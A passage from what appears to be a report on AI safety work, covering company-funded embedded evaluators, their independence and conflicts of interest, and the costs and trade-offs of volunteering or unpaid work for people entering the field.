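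In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, had helped lead Apollo's testing team in 2023. If employees are afraid to talk to evaluators, a larger evaluation team will not learn much more than a small one.

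The other weakness is that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they examine. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This would avoid the problem, but the work would again depend on the same few donors and grantmakers.

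Embedded evaluation is the quickest company-funded route, since the first teams started within about two months of the pledges. It is also the easiest to reverse. A company under pressure after an accident can hire five evaluators in the autumn and decline to renew their contracts the following spring, whereas an audit required by law must happen every year.

### Working without a post

Some people in the field advise newcomers not to wait for employers. One career changer, who had spent seven months of 2025 mainly on applications and found it discouraging, recommended that newcomers pick the risk they most want to reduce, find out who is already working on it, and offer those people specific help that could start immediately. If nobody is working on it, the career changer advised them to start something themselves.

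A few cases are encouraging. The coordinator of a group that runs a collection of AI safety websites handed it over to a volunteer who had been helping competently for some time. Another person began by volunteering for an information website and now works at Redwood Research. But these cases may be unrepresentative, because people are more likely to remember the volunteers who were hired. One web designer worked for two organisations for months without getting a paid contract.

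Full-time unpaid work is possible only for people with savings, a partner's income or parents who can support them. One commenter recommends having enough money for the planned period plus at least six months. For somebody who spends $2,500 a month and wants to try for a year, that means at least $45,000 (18 × $2,500). This commenter, a career changer, had support from the EA Hotel, which offers free or cheap food and lodging to people working on such projects and was short of money. Several commenters pointed out that parents, people with student debt and anyone supporting relatives would be taking a serious risk. Others had seen people made to feel that they weren't committed enough because they wouldn't leave a job or a degree.

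Most people could volunteer for a few hours a week alongside a job. Six hours a week for 50 weeks is 300 hours, or 0.17 FTE, which is enough to finish a small research project or maintain a useful website. For most newcomers, this is better advice than resigning, and it still gives them something to show an employer. It suits policy work less well, because inexperienced volunteers rarely get access to officials and can do harm if they lobby them.

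Unpaid work can start immediately, but it seldom creates a paid post. It mainly changes who gets the existing posts, favouring people who can afford to work without pay. It could even prevent a post from being created, since a nonprofit that gets its website built for free has less reason to ask a donor to fund a designer's salary.
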